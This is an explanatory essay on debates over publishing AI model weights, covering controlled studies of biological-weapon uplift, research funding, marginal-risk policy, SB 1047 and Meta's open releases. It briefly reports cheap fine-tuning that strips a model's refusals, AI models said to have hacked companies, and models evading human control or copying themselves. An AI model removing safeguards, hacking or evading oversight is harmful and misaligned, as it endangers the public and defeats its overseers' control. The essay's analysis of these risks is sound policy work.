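In November 2023 1a3orn published a long critique of the research on open models and biological weapons. 1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if people could not easily get the same information from a search engine, a textbook or a video, and if the lack of that information is what stops them from making a weapon. The physics of atomic bombs is in many books, for example, but few people can get refined uranium, so censoring the books would achieve little.

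The Llama 2 exercise had no control group of participants attempting the same task with only a search engine, so it could not show whether the model had helped anyone get further. The researchers themselves had written that online sources and scientific papers contained enough information to map out several feasible routes.

1a3orn also objected to the step from current models to future ones. If the argument was about what later models could do, an exercise with Llama 2 added little to it. 1a3orn imagined a world without good internet search until 2020, where researchers gave people a search engine, watched them find alarming information about viruses and warned that better search engines were coming. Most people would not conclude from this that the government should outlaw search.

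1a3orn also criticised how policy papers used such research. 1a3orn had followed every citation about biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Some of the citations led to statements by Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours but had not published the data behind its conclusions. Another led to an essay that called the risks "still largely speculative". The only experiment cited was an earlier exercise with MIT students, which was run by some of the researchers behind the Llama 2 exercise and also had no control group. At least one other policy paper relied on the same MIT exercise. The claim about biological risk therefore rested largely on one uncontrolled exercise and one company's judgement, though a reader who saw all the footnotes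 might think that several independent studies supported it.

One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of its biological sources. But the paper had stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were too dangerous, or making any prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn replied that the evidence concerned models in the distant future, while the policies were supposed to start soon.

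### What the authors conceded

In a detailed reply, a member of the team behind the Llama 2 exercise said the team had discussed a search-engine control beforehand and decided against it, but agreed that one would have made the work substantially more rigorous. Without one, the exercise did not establish that current open models significantly raise the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team member also thought it reasonable to ask whether the exercise had been necessary, since the team could perhaps have made its argument about future models without it. They had run it partly because policymakers often find it hard to see how a model could help a non-expert.

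The author still defended the main conclusion, arguing that people use language models both to look things up and as cheap tutors that can explain a concept or work out why an experiment failed. A beginner in a laboratory asks a senior student many such questions and could now ask a model. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research within three to ten years. If they expected the models to help legitimate researchers, they needed a reason to think the models would not help malicious ones.

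1a3orn responded that a closed model would also answer most of those questions, because ordinary questions about laboratory work look innocent. Restricting open weights would therefore prevent only the help that a closed model refuses or that its developer notices and stops. This is a good objection to counting all of a model's usefulness as a harm of open release. It weakens if closed developers get better at recognising suspicious patterns across many harmless-looking questions, since nobody can do this for a model on a private machine.

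A SecureBio employee made a different defence, arguing that people who study biological weapons often have evidence too dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of what persuaded them. The employee acknowledged that this also makes mistakes hard to catch. 1a3orn accepted the problem but thought that anyone asking for new laws because of secret information should meet an unusually high standard in everything they do publish.

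After these concessions, the exercise supported the modest conclusions that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they have, and that an altered Llama 2 could provide much of the relevant information to someone who asked the right questions. It remained unclear whether the altered model made an attack more likely.

### The studies with control groups

Two larger studies published in January 2024 compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported RAND's study. Forty-five researchers worked in 15 teams of three, and each team had seven weeks to plan a biological attack for an imaginary group such as a doomsday cult. The main comparison covered 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team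 had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 on its biology and on its practical organisation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which holds down the score of a plan that is strong in one respect and hopeless in the other. No plan was good enough to carry out. The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and those with a model averaged 3.30. This difference could easily have arisen by chance, since a gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time even if the models had no effect (p = 0.64).

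The skills of the team seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team of people who were very experienced with language models got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's careful reading of the scientific literature and said the model contributed little. The experts did not put this team's plan through the normal scoring process, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, despite having a model.

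The RAND study had so few teams that it could reliably detect only a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. They also used models that still had their safeguards, and one model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The study included the control group that Gopal and colleagues had left out, but it did not test a model without safeguards, which had been the purpose of their exercise.

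OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came closer to testing both. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the other group had the ordinary one. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks covering different stages of making a biological weapon. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten.

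| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | Standard | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI described the gains as "at most a mild uplift". None was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. When researchers test many differences at once, some will look real by chance, so each needs stronger evidence. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and so not needed the correction. It also argued that the usual methods guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

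The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but they both knew more biology and had the version without refusals, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. If the lack of refusals explains most of the gap, the study supports Gopal and colleagues' fear about removing safeguards. If expertise explains most of it, a novice with an altered open model might gain very little. A group of students with the unrestricted version would have helped separate the two explanations.

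The studies were also less independent than they seem. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, supplied 18 of RAND's 45 planners and wrote the tasks for OpenAI's study. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a reassuring result about its own product, though it published the details that make the result less reassuring. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat either study's findings as conclusive.

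### What the evidence shows in 2026

Models have since become much better at written tests of biology. In early 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting that SecureBio had designed to be hard to answer from textbooks. Models can now also help untrained people score highly on such tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 57 people new to biology. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer computer task.

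Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without (4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone.

Laboratory work has been harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five practical tasks related to work with viruses. Some had language models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet without AI. Only four or five people in each group (5% to 7%) finished the three core tasks, too few to show much about differences in final success. Across the tasks, the models improved performance by an estimated factor of 1.42, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that the models made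 performance worse, to 2.62. People with models did get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. SecureBio has challenged this explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models jointly with RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 did better. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop people.

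If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the Active Site result could go out of date quickly. But novices might make their own mistakes even with perfect advice, and an analysis of old conversations cannot rule that out. Repeating the trial with newer models would provide much stronger evidence.

The evidence that AI helps experts with planning is already stronger. In its 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 when planning a catastrophic biological attack, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although Anthropic's graders judged none of the plans fully workable. By mid-2026 nobody seemed to have published a controlled trial of experts in a real laboratory. This gap matters because most of the biosecurity specialists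 who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that existing models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND published their paper less than two years after its own study had found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible, since the models had improved a great deal in between. But examples of dangerous answers, like the Llama 2 exercise, do not show how far the user would have got without the model.

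Companies have become more cautious, partly because they cannot settle the question. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Newer tests do not always address this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation on tests that include predicting the results of 21 unpublished sets of experiments and planning simulated laboratory work. These tests measure what the model can do alone. A company can run them faster and more cheaply than a trial with people, but they are poor evidence of what a particular kind of attacker could achieve.

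Most of the evidence of uplift also comes from closed models. If AISI's general lag of four to eight months applies to biology, open models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, should appear between August and December 2026. Gopal and colleagues' prediction about future models now looks much more plausible than it did in 2023, at least for people who already have training. Their exercise still does little to support that prediction, and studies that included a control group provide better evidence.

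### Who paid for the research

1a3orn also made an accusation about money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had paid for the Llama 2 exercise. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. By 1a3orn's count, Open Philanthropy had also given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million dollars to a think tank behind another of the cited documents and $77,000 to the speculative essay's author. It had given at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose policy papers relied on this research.

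1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have been honestly curious about the risk but, through an unfortunate oversight, funded experiments that could not answer the question. Or it might have got the research it wanted, just good enough for a footnote in a paper whose authors already wished to ban open models. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie between the two, but accused Open Philanthropy of supporting research that would always give the same answer.

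Several people disputed the accusation. Someone who had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said that grantees generally chose their own projects, and could recall only one that the funder had suggested. Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded work on the opposite side. It had funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a researcher wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited as evidence that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Another paper supported by Open Philanthropy argued that AI contributes little to biological risk and that restricting access would not be an effective defence.

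Grantees' freedom does not fully answer the charge, because a funder can get one-sided research without giving instructions, by choosing people who already share its worries. The RAND study is better evidence against it. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. A month later, Mouton and colleagues published a result that weakened the case against open models. They listed their funding as gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's own income, without naming donors. So organisations funded by Open Philanthropy did publish unwelcome results. The narrower complaint still stands. The funder had paid for an exercise that could not have shown the risk to be small, and other grantees had cited an earlier exercise with the same flaw.

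These grants are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy weighed misuse against misalignment. About $2 million in 1a3orn's tally went to groups or people working on biology. The other $9 million or more went to two organisations that study many risks from AI, including loss of control.

Its public calls for proposals reveal more about its priorities. In November 2023 it asked for tests of how well AI agents could carry out important real-world tasks. It hoped they would be realistic enough that a high score would make a sceptical expert take catastrophic risks more seriously. Such tests matter for both dangers, since an agent that can break into computer networks could do so for a criminal or in pursuit of its own goals.

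In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, in the larger of the two AI calls. Most of the areas concerned misalignment, such as models that only pretend to accept their training, or ways to read a model's internal workings. A few were also relevant to misuse, such as defeating safeguards and making models forget dangerous knowledge. It is unclear whether misalignment received more money overall, because Open Philanthropy also funded work against misuse through a separate biosecurity programme and did not divide its grants into these two categories.

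Neither Open Philanthropy nor any other funder is on record as having changed its spending on misuse or misalignment because of an open-weight release, although the 2025 call came out less than three weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

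## Marginal risk in US policy and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 even the researchers most worried about open weights mostly accepted that existing models could not help someone cause a catastrophe. Some people wanted developers and governments to prepare restrictions before a much better model came out. Others first wanted evidence that a release would add to existing dangers, and in July 2024 the US Commerce Department largely agreed with them. A month later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest models before release, but the governor vetoed it.

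### When a model is too dangerous to publish

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first. (1a3orn had followed this paper's citations on biology.) They accepted that open source had done far more good than harm in most software and AI so far. But they thought AI models differed from ordinary software in ways that would increasingly favour attackers. Flaws in a model are slow and expensive to find, and often nobody knows how to fix them properly.

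Seger and colleagues saw options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get. A model too dangerous to publish one year might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. They wanted developers to assess how others could alter a model before deciding whether and how to release it, and governments to enforce safety measures if the stakes were high enough.

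The best-known reply was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Like 1a3orn, they complained that researchers kept describing harm people could do with open models without showing that the models made the harm more likely. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

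The two groups disagreed mainly over who has to prove what, and less about the facts than one might expect from the titles of their papers. Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about models that did not exist yet, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. Weak evidence is a reason to wait if a developer must show that a release is safe, but a reason to go ahead if critics must show that it adds danger.

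### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. They tried it on seven earlier studies. One was about spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message written for a particular victim. Its author, Julian Hazell, who also worked on the paper by Seger and colleagues, had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised emails for more than 600 British members of parliament. The six steps went as follows:

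1. **Identify the threat.** Who would attack, with what resources, and how? Hazell answered this clearly. He had in mind people with little skill who plan a scam and leave the writing to a model.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** How much damage does spear phishing do without open models? Hazell gave examples of successful scams but didn't assess their overall effect.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Hazell said little about how well this works.
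4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Do open models help criminals get past those filters? Hazell had no evidence on this.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Hazell discussed using AI to detect phishing, but not whether defenders needed anything beyond what they had.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** If writing a scam email was already cheap, for example, making it cheaper may change little. Hazell did not examine assumptions like this one.

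His study therefore showed that a model could write convincing scams cheaply. It did not show that publishing weights would lead to more successful scams. He used closed models, so he could hardly have measured how much risk open weights add.

Kapoor and colleagues found the same kind of gap in six of the seven studies, including the Llama 2 exercise. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The researchers stressed that an incomplete study could still be good, since its author might not have been trying to measure marginal risk.

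The method does not always favour open models. When the team applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they concluded that open image generators had added considerable risk. Anyone could adapt a generator to a particular victim and run it at home, and people had already suffered as a result. For automated searches for security flaws, they judged the added risk to be low. But that judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. It looks less safe since GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks in 2026. (Exploiting a flaw that a fix has revealed is easier than finding a new one, so the experiment doesn't refute the 2024 judgement directly.)

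Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their framework. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. They set aside AI takeover in a footnote, calling it speculative. One could adapt the method to takeover by comparing an open model with a closed one of equal ability, but the fourth step would be difficult because the first clear evidence of a takeover might come too late to act on.

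### The Commerce Department's advice

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. One section concerned "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The section told the Commerce Department to consult the public and advise the president, but it didn't restrict anything.

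The job went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 comments. Its report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), applied a strict version of the marginal-risk test. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

- It was greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It was greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines.
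- Future models would add it to what published models already made possible, since no policy could recall those.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to watch for specific dangers and prepare to act on them. Among cyber risks, it thought open weights might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception. But one possible remedy it suggested, better email filters, would help regardless of which model the attacker used.

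NTIA preferred monitoring to a ban for several reasons. A ban would cut off much of the research that could show how dangerous open models were, including work by academics who had no model of their own to study. It might push talent and investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries published similar models. Some commenters also thought the US Constitution might protect publishing weights as free speech. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and aim any later rules at a particular danger. But it would also cost money, and NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

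NTIA admitted that if the government waited for evidence, proof that a model was dangerous might arrive only after somebody had published the weights. Its answer was to test closed models first, as an early warning. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability, open models would probably follow within months or years, and the government could use the time in between. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway".

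However, a government would have little time to act. AISI's estimate for hacking in 2026 was four to seven months, during which the government would have to notice the ability, agree that it was dangerous, write a rule and defend it in court. It would also need other countries to cooperate, as NTIA pointed out. The plan could work only if officials had decided most of the response beforehand.

NTIA did sketch what settling it beforehand might look like. For each danger, the government would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, it could restrict weights. An appendix worked through the case of a model that helps people make a weapon. The response depended on how much training a person would still need and how easily they could buy the materials:

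| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
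| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

In NTIA's grid, "models" means restricting certain open weights and access to certain closed models, "materials" means restricting supplies, and "fine-tuning" means controlling what data customers may use to retrain closed models. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the actual thresholds.

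Still, the grid shows what sort of evidence would have changed NTIA's advice. In it, NTIA never suggests restricting models that only people with doctorates could use to make the weapon. NTIA meant this example to cover growth in the number of potential attackers, and treated sophisticated scientists who invent deadlier weapons as a separate danger. But some of the clearest evidence of uplift in 2026 came from biologists with doctorates, in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview. A government using only this grid would have had no reason to restrict the weights.

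The size limit also left fake sexual images, the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the best evidence of marginal risk, mostly outside the report's formal scope. NTIA noted that people were making these images with models far smaller than the order's definition required. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability as well. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

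NTIA offered even less to people who feared loss of control. The executive order had named evasion of human control as a danger, but NTIA put it in an endnote and called it "as-yet speculative". The endnote did make the useful point that someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and give it more freedom to act than the developer intended. NTIA thought AI agents were still too weak to warrant a fuller discussion. Its advice on marginal risk was therefore largely about what people might do with AI.

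*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about six months after the report came out. The idea of marginal risk outlasted the order. That same month, the International AI Safety Report, with contributions from experts in 30 countries, recorded broad agreement that people should judge openness by the risk it adds. Progress in measuring that risk has been slower. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observed that most evaluations still did not compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

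### Many small increases

Suppose 100 attacks of some kind succeed every year, and a government allows any release that would raise that number by no more than 10% above what existing models already make possible. If developers then publish ten models one after another, and each only just passes this test, successful attacks rise to about 259 a year (100 × 1.1¹⁰).

The problem arises because the baseline rises with each release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this "post-AI" baseline with a fixed "pre-AI" one, such as the technology of 2023. Against the fixed baseline, the first model in the example would add 10% and the tenth would bring the total increase to 159%. The paper reviewed AI companies' safety policies, found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant, and recommended that the companies specify it.

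Some company policies also allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released something equally dangerous, on the theory that the total risk will stay the same. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives two reasons the total might rise. Accidents such as bad medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, so a second careless company would add to the harm done by the first. One company dropping its safeguards could also lead several others to drop theirs at once. *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for endangering everyone. It adds that companies should agree not to build such systems, and that judging each release by its marginal risk makes the lack of an agreement seem normal.

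NTIA had anticipated part of this, writing that the existence of unsafe systems did not make it wise to publish another, and that the government should manage the risks of closed models as well as open ones. Kapoor and colleagues had allowed for more than one baseline.

If thousands of people already have a model just as dangerous, blocking the next one will prevent little harm and will deprive legitimate users of its benefits. That is a good practical reason to consider existing models when deciding whether to block a particular release. But the total risk may still be unacceptable, and a regulator who never checks it against a fixed baseline will not know when to spend more on defences or stop the next large jump in ability. Much of the argument comes from using one number to judge both the risk a release adds and the total risk.

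Even a well-chosen baseline describes only the situation on the day of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people may fine-tune a model afterwards and remove more of its protections. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new test.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have created legal duties before any disaster occurred, which was closer to what Seger and colleagues wanted. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a model as "covered" if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would count as the developer of a new covered model.

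Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have to test whether it could cause "critical harm", record enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees who reported problems to the state would have legal protection.

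Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. It also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when done by a person. Reportable incidents included a model doing things no user had asked for, and the escape of its weights. The bill therefore covered both misuse and loss of control, mostly through the same tests, plans and audits. NTIA had found it too early to say much about loss of control, but the bill's drafters evidently thought they could ask developers to check for it without knowing how likely it was.

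The bill had its own version of marginal risk. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other covered models and their copies did not qualify as alternative sources. A developer could cite a textbook or a search engine, but not a rival's equally dangerous frontier model. For information, at least, this kept new covered models from raising the baseline. The baseline could still rise with improvements in smaller models, which did count as sources.

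The hardest part of SB 1047 for anyone who wanted to publish weights was its treatment of modified copies. The safety plan had to explain how the developer would test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so it was not enough to show that the model refused dangerous requests on the day of release. The bill's definition of a fine-tuned copy was loosely drafted. Read literally, it required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the $200 fine-tuning that had stripped Llama 2 of its refusals. The separate duty to test for modifications had no such minimum.

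The shutdown rule was much easier to meet because it applied only to copies that the developer controlled, not to those on other people's computers. But this also meant that a shutdown could not have stopped other people from running a dangerous model once its weights were public, so preventing harm from such a model would have depended on the tests before release.

### Opposition, amendments and veto

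The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). OpenAI, whose best models were closed, also opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Supporters of open models had two main worries. The first was that people would hesitate to build on a model if somebody might later shut it down, as Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in August. The bill's final wording on shutdown addressed this fairly well. The second was that a developer might be liable for what strangers did with altered copies, which the bill addressed only in part.

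Supporters said on the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it was safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Supporters were probably right that, for a model that couldn't do anything very dangerous, the burden would be modest compared with a training cost of $100 million. But the bill might have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of more dangerous models, because developers had no reliable way to stop people from removing the safeguards. People who agreed with Seger and colleagues would say that this was the bill's purpose.

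Legislators made several concessions. An earlier draft let developers avoid some duties by giving "reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The final bill dropped this exemption and required "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. A version analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the rules. The final bill instead had a nine-member board, with one seat for a member of the open-source community. The largest fines applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offence ($10 million if the computation cost $100 million) and 30% for later offences.

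The most important change was to which models the bill covered. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By 3 July, a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). This reassured small developers but also exempted cheap copies. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for far less. A state agency could have updated the operations threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

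This may not matter much for loss of control. If the danger comes from the most capable systems, a law that covers the most expensive ones will usually cover those where it first appears. Misuse is different, because a criminal can wait for a copy that costs too little to be covered. The bill could not have kept a new ability from spreading, but it could still have helped by requiring a test when the ability first appeared, which would have given a clearer starting point for NTIA's runway.

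Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that its focus on the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should consider where people used AI and whether the use involved sensitive data or important decisions. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

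Newsom's point about smaller models was a good one, and the amendments had strengthened it. But it supports covering more models, which would have burdened open developers more. His other complaint, that the bill was too strict about basic uses of large models, supports looser rules. His veto message never mentions open weights. A year later he signed a narrower law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

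### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA's report. It had 405 billion weights, and Mark Zuckerberg called it the first open model at the frontier. Epoch AI's ratings support his claim. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so even this model would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, openly described Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. After years of following Apple's rules for phone apps, he also did not want to depend on a competitor's AI. He wanted other companies to use Llama to train smaller models, including by distillation. Mowshowitz, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, expected this use to be the release's main practical effect.

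Zuckerberg distinguished harm that the people running an AI intend from harm they don't. The unintended harms he listed included bad health advice and models that copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment, which are forms of misalignment. He argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because many people can examine them, much as programmers find bugs in open-source software.

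Openness works reasonably well for correcting bad health advice. Outsiders can test the model, publish what they find and train a better version, and a mistake affects one patient at a time. Openness works less well for misalignment. A programmer can read open-source code line by line, but not the 405 billion numbers that make up Meta's model, and Meta didn't publish the training data. Researchers can still learn a lot from the weights, but openness also causes some accidents. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

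How much openness helps with misalignment therefore depends on when the warning signs appear. If open models show them while still too weak to do much harm, thousands of researchers can study them early. But if the signs appear only in a system that is already dangerous, no one can recall it once it has been published.

Zuckerberg proposed his own marginal-risk test for intentional harm, in which developers should ask whether a model helps people do more harm than information they could quickly find with a search engine. He accepted that criminals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, but argued that governments and large companies would keep those criminals in check because they would have equally good models and far more computing power. Meta already protected its social networks this way, using stronger AI to catch people who used weaker systems.

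Zuckerberg's argument that larger actors can check smaller ones fits spam reasonably well, because Meta sees every message, can delete the bad ones and can tolerate missing a few. It applies poorly to attacks where the defender must succeed nearly every time or act through millions of other people. Against the Firefox attacks, even a defender with a thousand times the attacker's computing power would still depend on users installing the update. In biology, a government's computers could help design a vaccine, but making and distributing it would take far longer than running the model. Larger actors can check smaller ones more easily if they get each new ability first, but Zuckerberg hoped that everyone would have similar models at about the same time and predicted that Llama would lead the industry from 2025.

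He also argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. This is plausible, but a spy normally steals for one government, while a public release also reaches criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen the weights themselves. Meta's licence did not offer much protection either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's models although the terms prohibited it.

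Meta did not take the lead in 2025, and its next models, Llama 4, disappointed people. That July, Fortune reported Zuckerberg's new view that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In an August 2026 essay he again argued for open release, this time putting more weight on the danger of a few institutions controlling AI, and Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. Aguirre said that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control far more capable ones.

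This time Meta attached a condition to open release. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. In 2023 the senators had asked Meta whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to publish.

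## What DeepSeek reproduced and what it cost

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. People most often quoted its cost as $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for a single training run of V3, the model on which it then based R1.

### Training a model to reason

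Earlier language models usually began answering at once, though they often did better if a user asked them to work step by step. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed.

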